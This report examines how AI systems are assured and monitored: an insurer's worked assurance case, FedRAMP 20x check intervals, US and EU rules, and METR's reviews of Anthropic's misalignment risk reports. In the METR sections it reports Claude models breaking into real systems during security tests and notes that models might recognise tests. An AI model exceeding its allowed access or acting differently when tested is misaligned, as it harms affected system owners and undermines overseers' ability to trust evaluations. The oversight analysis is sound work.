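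| Who is asking | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A customer choosing a supplier | A year of test results, including failures, and notice of every model change | The supplier offers only a certificate and a benchmark score |
| An assessor | The code that runs the checks, a list of what nobody checks, and permission to plant faults | Staff can produce policies and screenshots but cannot repeat a check |
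| A regulator | The most recent alarms, who decided what to do, and how many people each fault harmed | Alarms never lead to a decision |

A year with no alarms at all also deserves a question, since the monitor may be broken.

### A claim, an argument and the evidence

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. The argument lets an outsider see which evidence supports which part of the claim, and what would happen if that evidence were wrong.

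Suppose the insurer makes this claim about its document assistant: mistaken automatic payments cost no more than $100,000 a month. Four smaller claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | New measurement that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic payment exceeds $500 | Nightly tests of the limit in the payment system | A payment of $500.01 goes through |
| The assistant makes at most 4,000 automatic payments a month | A counter in the payment system that blocks any more | A test payment goes through after the counter reaches 4,000 |
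| At most 5% of these payments are mistaken | Staff decided 800 randomly chosen approvals again over four weeks, and reversed 24 | Staff reverse 30 of the next 800 |
| The coming month will resemble those four weeks | The inventory lists no change to the model, its instructions or the types of claim | The supplier releases a new model |

The argument is a multiplication:

4,000 payments × $500 × 5% = $100,000

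The 24 reversals are 3% of the sample, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 4.4%, so the evidence supports the 5% limit. With 30 reversals, the rate would be 3.75%, but the interval would extend to about 5.3% and the possible loss to $106,000. The argument would then fail, but the claim could still be true, because many mistaken payments are probably much smaller than $500. The insurer could measure their size, or lower the payment limit to $450, which would reduce the possible loss to about $95,000. If it recalculates the interval every week, it needs one of the sequential methods described earlier.

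An assessor should also look for unstated assumptions. This case assumes that staff recognise a mistaken payment when they see it. If they miss a fifth of them, the upper limit rises from 4.4% to 5.5% and the argument fails, even though the assistant has not changed. The insurer can test this assumption by planting false claims in the weekly sample. It would also need one case for the privacy of the summaries and another for their accuracy, since a limit on mistaken payments doesn't show either.

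Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a much larger case of this kind. In one section, the company uses eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The claims include that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that safeguards would probably prevent harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about. Some claims rest on others; for example, the third, that severe and pervasive misalignment has very probably not gone unnoticed, has four supporting claims.

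Anthropic also lists ways the case could be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. But the claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", whereas the insurer's case uses numbers. This makes it harder for an outsider to decide when new evidence means a claim no longer holds.

### FedRAMP's automated checks

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has gone further than most in specifying how often a provider must check its own service. Its newer approval route, 20x, relies on automated checks of "key security indicators", short statements of what a secure service should achieve.

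FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for its 20x pilot, required providers to check the indicators for machines and software every 7 days at the lower security level and every 3 days at the higher one. Providers had to check everything else, such as staff procedures, at least every 3 months. Assessors could not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it. They also could not recommend approval or refusal, because FedRAMP made that decision itself.

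FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. They divide certified services into classes from A to D, with the strictest requirements in Class D, and also cover Rev5, the older route based on NIST's catalogue of controls. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) keeps the pilot's intervals:

| Route and class | How often the provider checks machines and software |
|---|---|
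| 20x, Class A | Every month (recommended) |
| 20x, Class B | Every 7 days (required) |
| 20x, Class C | Every 3 days (required) |
| 20x, Class D | No interval yet |
| Rev5, Class B | Every month (recommended) |
| Rev5, Classes C and D | Every month (required) |

The 3-month interval for everything else also remains. These rules became mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers must treat a failure of the checking process, such as a broken scanner, as a vulnerability in its own right and repair it.

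A short interval is of little use if repairs take months, so FedRAMP also recommends how quickly to reduce the danger from each flaw. For the most serious flaws, where an attacker could reach the system over the internet and would probably succeed, the recommended time is 4 days in Class B, 2 days in Class C and 12 hours in Class D.

FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require Class C providers to have at least two automated methods for each indicator and Class D providers to have at least four. An independent assessor examines the whole set at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to inspect the safeguards at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate. The pilot banned relying on screenshots, but the ban has been replaced by a slightly weaker note that assessors should not "simply review documentation or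 screenshots".

FedRAMP gives the example of a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic. The provider verifies that the blocking rules are in place, then validates them by measuring whether traffic is blocked. The insurer's assessor could check the rule against paying an invoice twice in the same way, by reading the rule in the payment system and then submitting a duplicate invoice.

Customers also receive regular evidence between assessments. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) includes a human-readable report every 3 months that summarises past and planned changes. A private company such as the insurer could ask for a similar report in its contract with a supplier.

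FedRAMP (2026) reviewed the results of its pilot, which ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. Reviews went faster when providers had defined in advance what counted as a failed check and the assessor had reviewed the code of the checks. Assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deep and broad their tests had to be. The review shows that providers can build such checks into their existing tools. It is weak evidence that the checks make services safer, because FedRAMP was judging its own pilot and reported no comparison of security incidents.

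### What the indicators leave out

The current list, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), contains 46 indicators in ten groups. Most concern infrastructure, accounts, logs, recovery, suppliers and settings. A few cover non-technical matters, such as staff training and executive support for security. None requires a provider to measure whether a model's answers are correct.

| Fault at the insurer | Would the indicators cover it? |
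|---|---|
| A former contractor's password still works | Yes, under the management of accounts |
| Someone replaces the fraud model's file | Yes, under cryptographic checks of integrity |
| A server's settings depart from the approved ones | Yes, under the review of configuration drift |
| An engineer loosens the assistant's payment instructions | Probably, if the insurer logs its prompts as part of the service |
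| The supplier's new model writes worse summaries | No, because supplier monitoring concerns security risks |
| The fraud model misjudges claims for electric cars | No |
| A summary reveals a customer's cancer to an authorised reader | No |

The indicator closest to validity calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment. A provider could include accuracy tests, but the wording doesn't require them. Such tests would also run only after a change to the service, so they could miss a decline in accuracy that begins when conditions outside the service change. Another indicator covers high availability, which is one part of reliability.

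This gap matters because FedRAMP gave priority to AI services, among others, in the pilot. A government buyer can reasonably conclude from a chatbot's 20x certification that the provider checks its infrastructure often. The certification is not evidence that the chatbot gives correct answers, so the buyer has to ask for that evidence separately. NIST's draft control overlays come a little closer to covering this because they include quality metrics.

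### Rules that reach the model's behaviour

The main rule on AI behaviour for US federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, and then monitor it for declining performance and harmful effects, at intervals they choose. The memorandum gave them a year to comply, and an agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

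Banks face less direct pressure. In November 2026 the OCC, the federal bank regulator, gave its examiners a framework with 16 components, including performance monitoring, testing, suppliers and internal audit. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may therefore need more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts text for staff. By that reasoning, the insurer's assistant would deserve close attention because it has a payment tool.

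The framework is guidance for examiners and its examples are meant to be illustrative, so it does not set out a list of duties for banks. The line between guidance and binding rules is less clear in practice. An opinion article in American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that earlier guidance on bank models was legally a rule. The article supports excluding generative AI from the 2026 version of that guidance, but criticises the regulators for providing no replacement, because examiners will still ask banks how they monitor and test such systems. The OCC's framework gives banks a better idea of what examiners will ask.

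The European Union's AI Act legally binds companies that supply or use AI in the EU, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions and defend against poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead the model. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, under a written plan. IBM, in a paper comparing the act with the US guidance for banks, says this monitoring is meant to detect "performance drift or unintended harm".

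In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed an amendment that delays the act's duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the amendment, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

In insurance, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The list's entry on credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The fraud score and the document assistant, which handle motor, home and travel claims, would therefore probably not be subject to the requirements of Articles 15 and 72, though the insurer would still have good reasons to monitor them.

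### Voluntary standards

Companies that no such law covers can use voluntary standards. The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, lists 243 control objectives for AI services, including an independent assessment at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An organisation that follows it decides what to monitor and when, audits itself at planned intervals, and has its managers review the results.

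An outside auditor can certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001 and usually returns every year. The certificate shows that the company has a working process for managing AI. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy, so two insurers could both be certified even if their fraud models flag very different numbers of honest customers. The Controls Matrix gives an assessor more specific safeguards to examine, but an assessor who visits once a year would still miss a fault that appeared in February and disappeared in June unless the insurer kept records between visits.

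| Rule or standard | Whom it binds | Does it cover the model's behaviour? | Shortest fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP 20x | Providers that want this certification | No | 3 days for automated checks, a year for independent assessment |
| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Yes, for high-impact uses | None |
| OCC framework | Nobody directly, though bank examiners use it | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | None |
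| AI Controls Matrix | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Partly | A year for independent assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Through targets the organisation chooses | None |

The rules that require the most frequent checks do not cover whether the AI's answers are correct, and the rules that do cover this set no interval. This is probably partly because the correct answers needed for comparison arrive much later than the results of a settings check. A customer who wants frequent validity checks has to write the measure, the interval and the threshold into the contract.

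### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the safety of its models. These outside reviews are unusually well documented because METR describes what it could see and what Anthropic could remove.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the eight-claim case described above. They call the review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and had no direct access to the company's systems. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

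The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than someone reading only the public report would have concluded.

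Jurkovic and colleagues were also cautious about their own work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement with Anthropic is best read as an informed judgement about the models of July 2026. If the models became much more capable, that judgement would lose its main support, even if the monitoring stayed just as good.

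Anthropic gave far more access for a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much. It shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

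The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing their conclusions cannot show how much the extra access helped. METR (2026) argues more generally for deep access in its June progress report. In an earlier project, broad analysis and good access allowed it to put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed. METR also considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than a single assessment of each model at release. For the insurer, the equivalent would be an assessor who returns every few months and examines all the workloads, including any that staff have started using since the last visit.

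### Independence, access and confidentiality

An outside reviewer can expose gaps by asking for records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. In August, Anthropic staff were collecting transcripts that METR had requested when they discovered a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have overlooked that set for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan selected and found no further cases as serious.

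It is disputed whether METR is independent enough to act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has close ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' independence standards.

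Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared this to government supervisors sometimes working inside a bank. Gyges's objection to the comparison is sound as far as authority goes, because a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot send its supervisor away. METR's findings are some evidence that its judgement is independent, since it told the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked and that a warning threshold might have been crossed. But they are not evidence of how METR would act if it were likely to lose its access over a harsh finding.

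Anthropic has since improved the terms. It announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. These changes answer part of the criticism about access, but Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues.

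More access also means that the reviewer sees more secrets, and the company will want to keep some of them out of print. The terms have varied:

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | Protection for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | The internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part | METR disclosed the veto and stated that there were no redactions |
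| METR, November | The private report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | METR could disclose that redactions existed, and whether a finding depended on them |

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* alongside the November review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. Because the company could not redact in secret, readers at least know that the evidence exists.

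A reviewer can also show how a company's comments or corrections affected the result. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report. The second took into account changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the report. Both versions include an appendix on the review process and the differences between them. For its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence it had used. The non-public evidence included passages missing from the public report, as well as Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

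The insurer could adopt similar terms on a smaller scale. Its assessor could read medical summaries only on the insurer's computers and take away error counts without names. The insurer could remove personal details and security weaknesses from the published findings, as long as the assessor may state what kind of material was removed and whether a conclusion depends on it. The board could appoint the assessor for a fixed term so that the head of claims cannot replace one who reports bad news.

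### Outside auditors for the largest companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September.

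Companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor appointed in December may not yet know which controls to examine or what evidence will be enough. Assessors in the FedRAMP pilot had the same trouble even with written rules. A company could reduce the problem by signing a first contract that covers only an inventory of its systems and monitors, then agreeing the tests once the standards are out. Customers who receive an audit report should check which standard the auditor applied, which systems were in scope, and whether the auditor was free to publish an unfavourable finding.
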